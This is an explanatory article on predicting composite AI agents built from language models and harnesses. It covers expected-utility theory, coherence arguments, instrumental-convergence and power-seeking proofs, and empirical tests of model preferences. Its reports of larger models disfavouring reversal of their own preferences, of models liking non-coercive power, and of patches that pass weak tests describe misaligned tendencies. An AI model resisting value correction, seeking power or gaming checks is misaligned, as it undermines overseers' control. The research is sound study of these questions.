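# Predicting composite AI agents without expected-utility theory: process models, control theory, organizational theory and complex-systems analysis

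## What is a composite AI agent, and what does predicting one mean?

A composite AI agent is a system of one or more language models plus the code, tools, memory and checks that run them in a loop. A language model alone takes text in and gives text back. Inside the loop, its output can also open a file, start a program or search the web, and the result comes back as new input, so the system can work for hours without human input. Examples include coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

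The field has no standard name for composite AI agents. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic LLMs", where LLM stands for large language model. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) applies the term "compound AI system" to any system that performs a task with several interacting components, including multi-agent systems. "Composite agent" covers both, including a single model with a few tools.

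People who build, buy or regulate such a system want to know beforehand how it will behave and how it will fail. Decision theory describes an agent as something that holds one objective and picks whichever action serves it best. A composite agent may contain nothing that matches this description, because of how its parts are combined.

### The model and its harness

A language model is a learned function that maps an input, called its context, to an output. It keeps nothing between calls, so any trace of earlier work in its input comes from another program, the harness (many papers say "scaffold"). The harness is the code that builds the model's input, runs its tools, stores state and decides when to stop. van Duijn and colleagues summarize the relation as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The longer list in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also includes when checks run, how the system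 recovers from failures and how several model calls fit together.

Not every wrapper around a model qualifies. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions:

- a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation;
- an interface through which the model can read and change something outside itself;
- active management of what enters and leaves the model's context;
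- at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model obeys.

The condition about control is the least obvious. A harness that offers no delete command meets it, as does a cap on the number of attempts or a test that ordinary code runs after every edit. A prompt instruction not to delete files does not meet it, because its effect depends on the model. A single model in a loop with tools and limits counts as a composite agent under de Macedo's conditions.

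In machine learning, "harness" can also mean the software that runs a benchmark and scores the results, such as the one for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Unlike an agent harness, an evaluation harness is not part of the agent it measures.

The model receives only the part of the system's state that the harness passes on. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this and therefore treats the harness as the controller of the whole system. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) places the boundary between model and harness in the same place. Permissions, stopping rules, retry rules and the format of memory are in ordinary code, and they reach the model only if the harness writes them into the model's input.

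### The loop, the memory and the components

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent runs. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the walled-off area in which commands may run) and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model outputs a message for the user with no tool call, which ends the turn. A run's trajectory is the full record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and results, in order.

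The prompt cannot grow indefinitely because every model has a context window, a limit on the combined length of one call's input and output. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it, a step Bolin calls compaction. Anything the list omits may still exist on disk, but it is no longer in the model's input.

Other memory persists after the run ends. *AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-fixing system that saves each task that passes its final check, along with the code, in a database and retrieves the most similar ones when a new task arrives. If the check wrongly accepts a fix, that fix can become a worked example in a later run.

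A composite agent may also divide the work among components, each with its own role, such as planner, coder, tester or reviewer. The components may differ only in their prompts. AgentForge's Planner, Coder, Tester, Debugger and Critic are all calls to the same base model with different instructions. Components usually pass work to one another as text. An engineer at Anthropic built a system whose planner, generator and evaluator communicated by writing and reading files. Before the generator wrote code for a feature, it exchanged proposals with the evaluator until they agreed on what "done" would mean.

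### A software-repair system

A hypothetical system for repairing software, simpler than most real ones, has four components and a harness. A user reports that an online shop's date function rejects 29 February. The planner runs once. It reads the report and the repository (the folder holding all the program's code) and writes a short plan that names the file to change and the behavior to restore.

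In each round that follows, the coder reads the plan and any feedback so far and edits the code. The tester writes or updates tests, and the harness runs them in a sandbox. If a test fails, the error output goes back to the coder and the next round starts. If all tests pass, the reviewer reads the change and either approves it or lists objections, which also go back to the coder. The harness ends the run when the tests pass and the reviewer approves. If that hasn't happened after 20 rounds, the harness ends the run anyway and gives the user the latest version with a note that the code did not pass both checks. Here, "approves" means only that the reviewer's output contains a fixed word that the harness looks for.

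Published systems come close to this. *AgentMesh* (2025) has a planner, a coder, a debugger and a reviewer, and it tests and fixes the code until the code appears to work or it reaches a set number of attempts. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), a survey of repair systems, covers several more with reviewers, critics and retry loops.

ExecCritic and AgentForge differ in what happens when they reach their retry limit. In *ExecCritic* (2026), repair ends as soon as a candidate validly passes the test. If the fifth revision still fails, the controller submits the latest candidate without any further decision by the model. AgentForge allows three retries by default. After that, its published algorithm moves on even if the tests still fail, and the Critic's verdict alone determines whether the user gets the code or a notice of failure. Two systems with the same retry limit can therefore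 deliver different results when they reach it.

### Where the objective sits

The user of the repair system wants the bug fixed and everything else left intact, but no component has that as its task. The planner's task is to write a plan, the coder's is to satisfy the plan and the feedback, the tester's is to write tests, and the reviewer's is to judge the change it is given. The harness ends the loop when its count reaches 20 or when the tests pass and the reviewer approves. Together these parts may well deliver what the user wants. But the second stopping condition exists only as a line of code, and it is a stand-in for the user's aim, because tests can miss the bug and a reviewer can approve a bad change.

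The formulas in AgentForge show the same gap. Kumar and colleagues define an objective for the whole system, in which a repair earns a reward of 1 if every test the bug broke now passes and every test that passed before still does, and 0 otherwise. During a run, however, the loop checks the code against tests written by the Tester, and accepts it if there is no error output and neither "FAILED" nor "ERROR" appears in the printed results. The reward defines success for people analyzing the system, but none of the five components uses it. Similarly, *Optimas* (2025), a method for tuning such systems, takes a user-supplied function that scores the final output and searches for component settings that raise the score. That function shapes the components before the run, but none of them needs to represent it during the run.

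A component can still hold the objective. In Codex the user's request is in the prompt at every call, at least until compaction, and a designer could paste the bug report into all four prompts of the repair system. An observer can also describe the whole system as if it had an objective, even when no component holds one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that the label only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. On that view, asking whether the repair system has a goal means asking whether a model that includes a goal describes the system well.

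### Five kinds of prediction

Asking only whether a composite agent will work is too coarse. One may want to predict which failure will occur, where in the system it will arise, how often, under what changed conditions, and how the system will respond when someone intervenes. An observer outside the system makes all of these forecasts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "predictability" to mean how well an agent's own stated confidence matches its results.

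Predicting which failure will occur requires a list of failure types. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures by where they appear in a trajectory. Reasoning failures include missing information and ignored instructions. Control-flow failures are runs that stop too early, fail to stop or repeat a step without reason. Action failures are tool calls that go wrong. A repair run that repeats the same edit for all 20 rounds is a control-flow failure. A patch that passes weak tests without fixing the bug is harder to classify, and worse for the user, because the run appears to have succeeded.

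A failure may not appear where it began. Suppose the planner names the wrong file. The coder edits that file as instructed, the tester writes tests for the planned change, and the tests pass. The first visible sign is an objection from the reviewer or a complaint from a customer born on 29 February. A prediction of a failure's location has to name a component or a hand-off between two components. According to *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), some failures of the whole system cannot be explained by combining explanations of its components.

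Measuring *how often* a system fails requires repeated runs, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. The repair system may fix a bug in one run and fail on the same bug in the next. An average success rate doesn't show how much results vary between runs on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average, over all tasks, of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs on one task that succeed. Suppose one system repairs five of ten bugs every time and never repairs the other five. Its *p* is always 1 or 0, so its consistency is 1. Another system repairs each of the ten bugs in half of its runs, so its *p* is always 0.5 and its consistency is 0. Both have a success rate of 50%.

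*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also distinguishes forecasting that a bug is hard from forecasting that a particular run is going wrong. The first helps someone decide whether to try the bug at all, or with which model, while justifying stopping a run halfway requires the second. Even an exact rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the case of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

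Any such rate applies to the conditions under which it was measured. To test performance under *changed conditions*, Rabanser and colleagues disturb the infrastructure (a tool times out), the surface of the environment (a database returns its fields in another order) and the wording of the request. They divide the success rate under the disturbance by the ordinary success rate and cap the result at 1, so a fall from 60% to 45% gives a score of 0.75. The harness is also one of the conditions. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools are available, how the system manages context or how the loop ends, even when the model stays the same. For the repair system, a new version of the test software that prints its errors in another format would be reason enough to ask whether the measured rate still holds.

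An *intervention*, unlike a change of conditions, is a change someone makes in order to alter what the system does. For example, a person might reject a patch in round 7, add a test, or replace the reviewer with a stricter one. Forecasting an intervention means predicting how the rest of the system will respond, as well as whether the change will have its intended effect. A stricter reviewer might stop bad patches, but it might also push more runs to the 20-round limit, or lead the coder to produce changes that meet the reviewer's objections without fixing the bug.

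### What each framework describes

Expected-utility theory describes a choice by an agent with one fixed utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest average score, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A process model describes the steps of a repair run as moves between states, such as "tests fail" or "waiting for review", each with a measured probability. Control theory describes a loop in which output returns as input, and mainly measures how strongly the system corrects an error and how long the correction is delayed. Organizational theory describes roles, and how the members of an organization divide work, hand it over and check one another. Complex-systems analysis describes a population of interacting agents whose joint behavior can show patterns that no agent shows alone, as might happen if a thousand copies of the repair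 system worked on shared code.

Safety engineers also have hazard methods, which start from a loss that people want to prevent and work back to the system states that could lead to it.

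## What does expected-utility theory predict about an agent?

Expected-utility theory predicts that an agent will take the action with the highest expected utility. If p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, and *u*(*o*) is the utility of that outcome, the expected utility of the action is:

EU(*a*) = Σₒ p(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

An agent that always chooses this way is an expected-utility maximizer.

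Suppose a single agent with one utility function has to repair the shop software that rejects 29 February. It assigns utility 1 to a clean fix, 0.3 to a fix that breaks another feature, and 0 to no fix. If it edits the function by hand, it expects these outcomes with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the expected utility is 0.83. If it swaps in a ready-made date library, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and the expected utility is 0.775. The theory therefore predicts that the agent will edit the function by hand.

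### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this formula from conditions on preferences alone. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, restates their theorem. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. For any lotteries L, M and N, the axioms are:

- Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
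- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L and N to a mixture of M and N in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of L and N is worse than M.

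If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected utility. The converse also holds. The function is unique up to replacing *u* by *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than 0, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. So saying that one outcome has "twice the utility" of another is meaningless. The 0.3 in the example is meaningful because it is fixed relative to the other two values. It means that the agent is indifferent between a certain fix that breaks another feature and a lottery with a 30% chance of a clean fix and a 70% chance of no fix.

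An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses *as if* it maximized the expected value of *u*. It need not store *u* or calculate that value. The axioms put no limit on which outcomes *u* can rank highly, and the theorem is no evidence that any real system satisfies them. Levine calls the theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, because exact maximization would mean searching an enormous space of possible futures.

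### What a known utility function predicts

Where the axioms hold, a few facts about *u* predict many choices. An observer who has measured the repair agent's indifference point at 30% can predict its next choice between a certain fix that breaks another feature and a risky rewrite that yields either a clean fix or nothing. The agent takes the rewrite if the chance of success is 40% and refuses if the chance is 20%. The wording of the request makes no difference as long as the outcomes and probabilities stay the same. A system whose indifference point shifts with the wording does not have one utility function over these outcomes.

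The theory also predicts what happens when someone blocks a route. If an administrator removes the agent's permission to edit the file, a fixed script would attempt the edit and fail. A maximizer would switch to the library, because editing by hand now has almost no expected utility. Making this prediction requires knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs, but not its internal steps. Relying on blocking a single route is therefore risky, because the next-best route may be one that the administrator never considered.

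The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. For example, an agent that repairs software and one that translates manuals both need computer time and access to files, and neither can finish if someone switches it off.

### Must a capable agent be coherent?

All three predictions assume a coherent agent, one that satisfies the axioms. The usual reason to expect an advanced AI system to be coherent is that incoherence leads to losses. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. The agent will pay a little to swap its apple for a quince, then pay again to swap the quince for a pear, and again to swap the pear for an apple. It ends up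 with the same apple and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump. According to the coherence argument, a sufficiently capable agent will not leave itself open to such losses, so it will satisfy the axioms and behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first step. Advocates often cite "coherence theorems", but Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or expose itself to avoidable losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve losses. The Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

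Much of the dispute is about completeness. An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent, in which case any small bonus to one option decides the choice, or it may have a *preferential gap*, in which case a small bonus may not. A programmer who cannot choose between a fast patch and a readable patch may still be unable to choose after the fast patch becomes one millisecond faster. An agent with preferential gaps violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality doesn't require complete preferences.

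An agent with gaps in its preferences can make trades that leave it worse off, but its preferences don't force it to. Suppose it trades the fast patch for the readable one, then trades that for a slightly slower version of the fast patch. It ends up with a worse patch than it started with, though it could have refused either trade without acting against any preference. Thornley proposes the Caprice Rule, and defends it in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Under this rule, an agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the fast patch, it refuses the slower version.

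Defenders of the argument can appeal to selection instead of theorems. Levine suggests that competition may eliminate agents that lose resources by trading in circles, leaving those that an observer can model well as maximizers. AI Impacts accepts that some such pressure exists, but says it changes an agent only if the agent detects the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, the prospect of loss is what motivates the agent, and the agent can alter its own preferences. The pressure may therefore be too weak to matter. In a composite agent, the developer rather than the agent probably notices the loss, and may well fix it by editing a prompt or a line of the harness, without making the agent more coherent in general.

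### Three coherent components and one circular choice

Even if every component is coherent, the whole system may not be. Suppose the repair system has produced three patches, A, B and C. The planner ranks them A, B, C. The tester ranks them B, C, A, and the reviewer ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is complete and transitive. The harness compares the patches in pairs and goes with the majority:

| Comparison | Votes for the winner | Winner |
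|---|---|---|
| A against B | planner, reviewer | A |
| B against C | planner, tester | B |
| C against A | tester, reviewer | C |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function over the three patches can fit these preferences, because it would need *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A). Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

The outcome then depends on details of the harness that perhaps nobody thought of as decisions. If the harness compares A with B first and then sets the winner against C, it delivers C. If it starts with B and C, it delivers A. If it keeps replacing the current patch with whichever one beats it, the run goes from A to C to B and back to A, and the model calls for each swap cost money. If the run starts from A, the user gets B with a limit of 20 swaps and A with a limit of 21.

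Adding up utilities instead of counting votes would remove the cycle, but the winner would then depend on another arbitrary choice, the scale the designer uses for each component's utilities. Suppose each component gives its favorite patch 1, its second choice 0.5 and its last choice 0. All three patches then total 1.5. If the planner's utilities are doubled, A wins with 2.5, against 2 for B and 1.5 for C. The planner's preferences are the same in both cases, because the theorem fixes a utility function only up to its scale.

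Now suppose the harness replaces the current patch only if all three components agree. No swap among A, B and C can pass, because the component that ranks the current patch first will reject the swap. The system therefore keeps whichever patch it found first. It has no preference between any two of the three, so its preferences are incomplete, and it can't cycle among them. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, makes this point with a pizza committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and together they keep whichever they already have. The committee has no utility function over toppings, but nobody can exploit it.

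Wentworth also showed that a committee with vetoes can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. The smallest such committee may have fewer members than the real one. For the three patches, two members are enough, with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A. So an outside observer can't infer the number of components from the system's choices. Wentworth's larger example is a financial market, whose choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and therefore on the market's history. In the repair system, the corresponding history is the order in which the coder produced the patches.

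Wentworth later withdrew the claim that such a system wastes nothing. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell describe two people who share a pizza and accept random offers to swap it only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both. Their vetoes block the swaps from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni. If each person gives up one veto, the pizza can move from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of offer comes up more often than the other, they can randomize which vetoes they give up, so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same and both gain on average. On this argument, a group with vetoes has an incentive to become a single maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell call the argument an intuitive sketch and note that it may fail if the members expect different offers.

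In the comments, Thornley and Wentworth disagree about whether an agent that follows the Caprice Rule has any reason to complete its preferences this way. Wentworth objects that the rule requires knowing in advance which trades will come up. Thornley answers that the agent can assign probabilities to future trades and compare the resulting lotteries. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formally develops a related rule. The agent makes a plan that is acceptable at the outset, and the rule keeps it from accepting sure losses or passing up sure gains. One commenter on that post objects that this settles the missing preferences at the first step, so the agent soon acts as if its preferences had been complete all along.

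In the repair system, components can't sign a contract unless the harness gives them a way to do so. The developer can remove a veto, and so can an automatic tuning method such as Optimas, if it can change that part of the system and the change raises the overall score. The gaps stay until the components sign a contract or a veto is removed.

### Any behavior maximizes something

A defender of the theory can still fit a utility function to the system that circles through A, C and B by treating entire histories as outcomes. The system maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of swaps it made and 0 to every other sequence. AI Impacts credits the researcher Rohin Shah with the point that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because some utility function ranks that history highest. The same applies to the fruit trader, who may simply value the round trip.

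Such a function is useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down until the run is over. To get a forecast, the observer has to restrict what utility may depend on, for example to the final state of the code and the cost of the run. Under that restriction, the circling system is incoherent, and evidence can refute the claim that some other system is a maximizer. The restriction comes from the observer's judgment about what the system could plausibly care about, not from the axioms.

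AI Impacts gives reasons to think that judgment is often easy. An AI system with anything like preferences probably starts out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably end up with a less wasteful version of those preferences rather than a taste for one peculiar sequence of actions. AI Impacts compares an incoherent system to a company that cycles through three chief executives and wastes effort introducing and reversing their policies. This account of how agents change is a plausible hypothesis, but no theorem supports it.

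### What past behavior leaves open

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how well an observer can predict an agent after watching it, under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent has a world model, an account of which variables cause which, and takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. It is also *grounded*, which means its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer sees the situations, decisions, outcomes and utilities, but not the model. The observer then has to predict the agent's decision in a changed environment. The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision there, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

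Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure state. Among them, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. Among the other 60%, each treatment succeeds a third of the time. Then every patient starts taking a second drug that forces blood pressure into that state. Treatment 1 did at least as well in both groups, so it looks like the better choice.

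However, the agent may not believe that it is. Patients who reach the blood-pressure state naturally may differ from those the drug puts there, and the earlier data include no patients whom the drug put there. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both match the data exactly. In one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of patients on the new drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An optimal agent could hold either model, and we can't tell which from its past behavior.

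The theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. In the simple case where the agent sees nothing about a patient before choosing, an observer can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1's worst case is better than treatment 0's best case. The worst case for treatment 1 is that it fails for every patient who was not naturally in the blood-pressure state, and the best case for treatment 0 is that it succeeds for all of them. Treatment 1 then succeeds for 40% of all patients and treatment 0 for 80% (20% plus 60%), so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. Prediction works when the new conditions were already common in the old data. If 95% of patients had naturally been in the state, with the same success rates among them, the figures would be 95% and 52.5%, and the observer could be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1.

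An observer can learn more by deliberately changing the agent's environment. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that applies when the observer already knows the agent's utility function. If the agent chooses nearly optimally across a large family of interventions, the observer can infer an approximate causal model of its environment from the points at which it switches decisions. The method fails when the utility function is unknown, because many combinations of a goal and a world model produce the same behavior.

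An observer of the repair system is worse off in one respect, because the system may be neither optimal nor grounded. This widens the range of behavior compatible with its record. But the observer can read the harness code, which contains the stopping rules and permissions. Bellot and colleagues' calculation does not use this information.

### Power-seeking when nobody knows the goal

If instrumental convergence holds, we can predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing *u*. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this idea by modeling the agent's desires as random values, one for each possible way the world could turn out. The values are independent and have the same mean, and each is distributed symmetrically around it. Gallow then asks whether an ideal expected-utility maximizer with these desires would choose some kinds of action more often than others.

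With only two actions, whatever they are, random desires are as likely to favor one as the other. With three or more, a bias appears toward actions that leave less to chance. Gallow derives this bias by further assuming that the random values follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every outcome. Expected utility is a weighted average, so it tends to stay near the middle when an action has many uncertain outcomes. The expected utility of an action with one certain outcome varies more, so that action is more often the best of the set (and also more often the worst). The spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes, which is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for an even chance between two and 0.5 for an even chance among four. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, three actions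 have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

Gallow finds two more biases in decisions that unfold over several steps. The first favors actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent can take prize *a* today or wait and choose one of four others. It will wait unless it values *a* above all four, so if the five values are independent draws from the same distribution, it will wait four times in five. The second bias favors keeping one's present desires. An agent that keeps them can later pick the better of two options, while an agent that changes them may be steered to a fixed one. In Gallow's simple example, which has three possible end states with values drawn the same way, keeping them is the better choice two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve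 its goals.

None of this amounts to a general drive for power. Gallow finds no bias toward survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement as such. A preference for more choices can work against survival. In a game where the safe option ends play and a round of Russian roulette gives survivors another choice, Gallow's random agent will probably choose the roulette, all else being equal. In a comment on a draft of the paper, he adds that plans for gaining power open up many later choices, which makes such an agent more likely to choose them, but also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely to. He doesn't know which effect is stronger.

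The result depends heavily on the assumption that an agent's desires are drawn at random, which Gallow grants only for the sake of argument. Developers don't choose desires this way, and he thinks it fair to suspect that an AI system trained for a task is more likely to want to do it. His result therefore applies to arguments that begin from ignorance about the agent's goals, and is weak evidence about any particular system.

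Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original thesis. He also assumes an expected-utility maximizer with a random utility function, but doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent. He defines power by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option enlarges the set in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually qualifies too, on the idealized assumption that a surviving agent can do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened without it.

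Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that any notion of power that random agents tend to pursue leaves some pairs of options unranked. He expects the thesis to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He is also skeptical of the argument that optimization turns every capable agent into an expected-utility maximizer, although his own proofs assume that agents maximize expected utility.

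Suppose the repair agent can ask for write access to the whole repository. If asking leaves it able to do everything it could do before, Tarsney's result predicts that a maximizer with an unknown goal is more likely to ask than not. If asking uses up one of its 20 rounds, the prediction depends on how much the agent values a round, and so on its utility function.

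## Do language-model agents behave like utility maximizers?

Expected-utility theory can predict a system's choices only if a single utility function fits them. To test this, researchers ask a language model thousands of questions and check whether a single utility maximizer could have given all the answers. They also run a model many times on the same task to see whether its failures repeat. Most of these experiments use a model that answers a prompt and stops. Few run the model in a loop with tools, so there is much less evidence about composite agents than about the models inside them.

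### Preferences in forced choices

The strongest evidence that large models have something like a utility function comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 bare models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". Because a model may favor whichever option comes first, they showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each option.

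They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the fitted utility is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² rather than a single number. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A good fit means one ranking explains most of the choices.

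The fit improved with model scale, which Mazeika and colleagues approximated by the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the fruit trader's, compared with a quarter if the choices were made by coin flip. Larger models also came closer to the expected-utility formula, in that the utility they gave to a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was nearer to the average utility of its outcomes. This was also true when the question named an uncertain event, such as an election, and the model had to estimate the probabilities.

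Two further experiments concern goals more directly. In the first, which used 20 small scenarios with two starting states and two end states each, larger models tended to value a starting state according to where it was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. In the second, models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their own highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the fitted utilities failed to predict a large minority of answers.

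Some of the fitted preferences bear on instrumental convergence. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially when those preferences were strong, which matches the bias toward keeping present desires that Gallow describes. Models of every scale moderately liked non-coercive power, but larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues note that none of this shows present models actively resisting changes to their values.

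Preferences can be coherent without being good. For example, the utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### What happens when the question changes

Fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is fairly easy. A harder test is whether the function predicts answers to slightly different questions. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most attractive. A ladder might run from a slight improvement in a town's air to a dramatic one. A model that prefers the middle version to some other outcome should also prefer every higher version to that outcome. If it doesn't, its preferences form a cycle: it ranks a higher version above the middle one, the middle one above the other outcome, and the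 other outcome above the higher version.

Ajayi and colleagues compared all seven versions on 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times for each pair. For each ladder and alternative they asked whether the model's rate of choosing the ladder outcome ever fell as the outcome improved. These are the shares of cases in which it never fell, for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
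|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

"Reasoning", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raised the score at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns. The largest model's lower score runs against the trend with scale in *Utility Engineering*, although three sizes of one model are a narrower sample than 23 models. The test is also strict, because a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. The ladders depend on the judgment of other models, since Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked their order, so a model with orderly but unusual values could fail. Even so, an observer who knew how GPT-5.4 ranked the original outcomes would often be wrong about the improved ones.

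The evidence from moral choices is similarly mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of short moral scenarios, which varied in severity and in the order of the options. It reports that a single ranking of moral principles fitted the choices in 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set. Only 8 of the 60 met a stricter standard, which required the model to choose one option in at least nine cases out of ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, passed the looser test on 10 of its 12 sets.

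A model may also rank options correctly but give inconsistent estimates of how much more one is worth than another. Suppose it estimates that a customer would pay $30 for one book and $20 for another. It should then estimate that the customer would pay $10 to swap the cheaper book for the more expensive one. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. They studied a model's judgments about what a person wants, so the result matters most for agents that buy or book things on someone's behalf.

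Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, while those that answered without reasoning often failed basic requirements. With reasoning turned on, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 took gambles almost exactly when their expected payoff exceeded the sure amount. When a prompt induced mild fear, the model almost never gambled, whatever the odds.

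This sensitivity to prompts matters for composite agents because the harness writes the prompts. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between goods so consistently that, on average, cutting the budgets by about 0.3% would have removed every contradiction. However, the tasks offered only two goods and few budgets, which makes contradictions less likely. In another experiment it describes, giving a model a role, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made its choices substantially less consistent. Andrews therefore suggests testing consistency within one role at a time. The repair system's planner, coder, tester and reviewer may all be the same model, but their different instructions could give them different preferences, and a utility function measured with a neutral prompt might fit none of them.

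### Stated probabilities and medical choices

Maximizing expected utility requires beliefs as well as preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* whether the probabilities a model states could be the beliefs behind its choices. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all as bare models, on medical cases about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one prompt, the model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate prompt with the same facts, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

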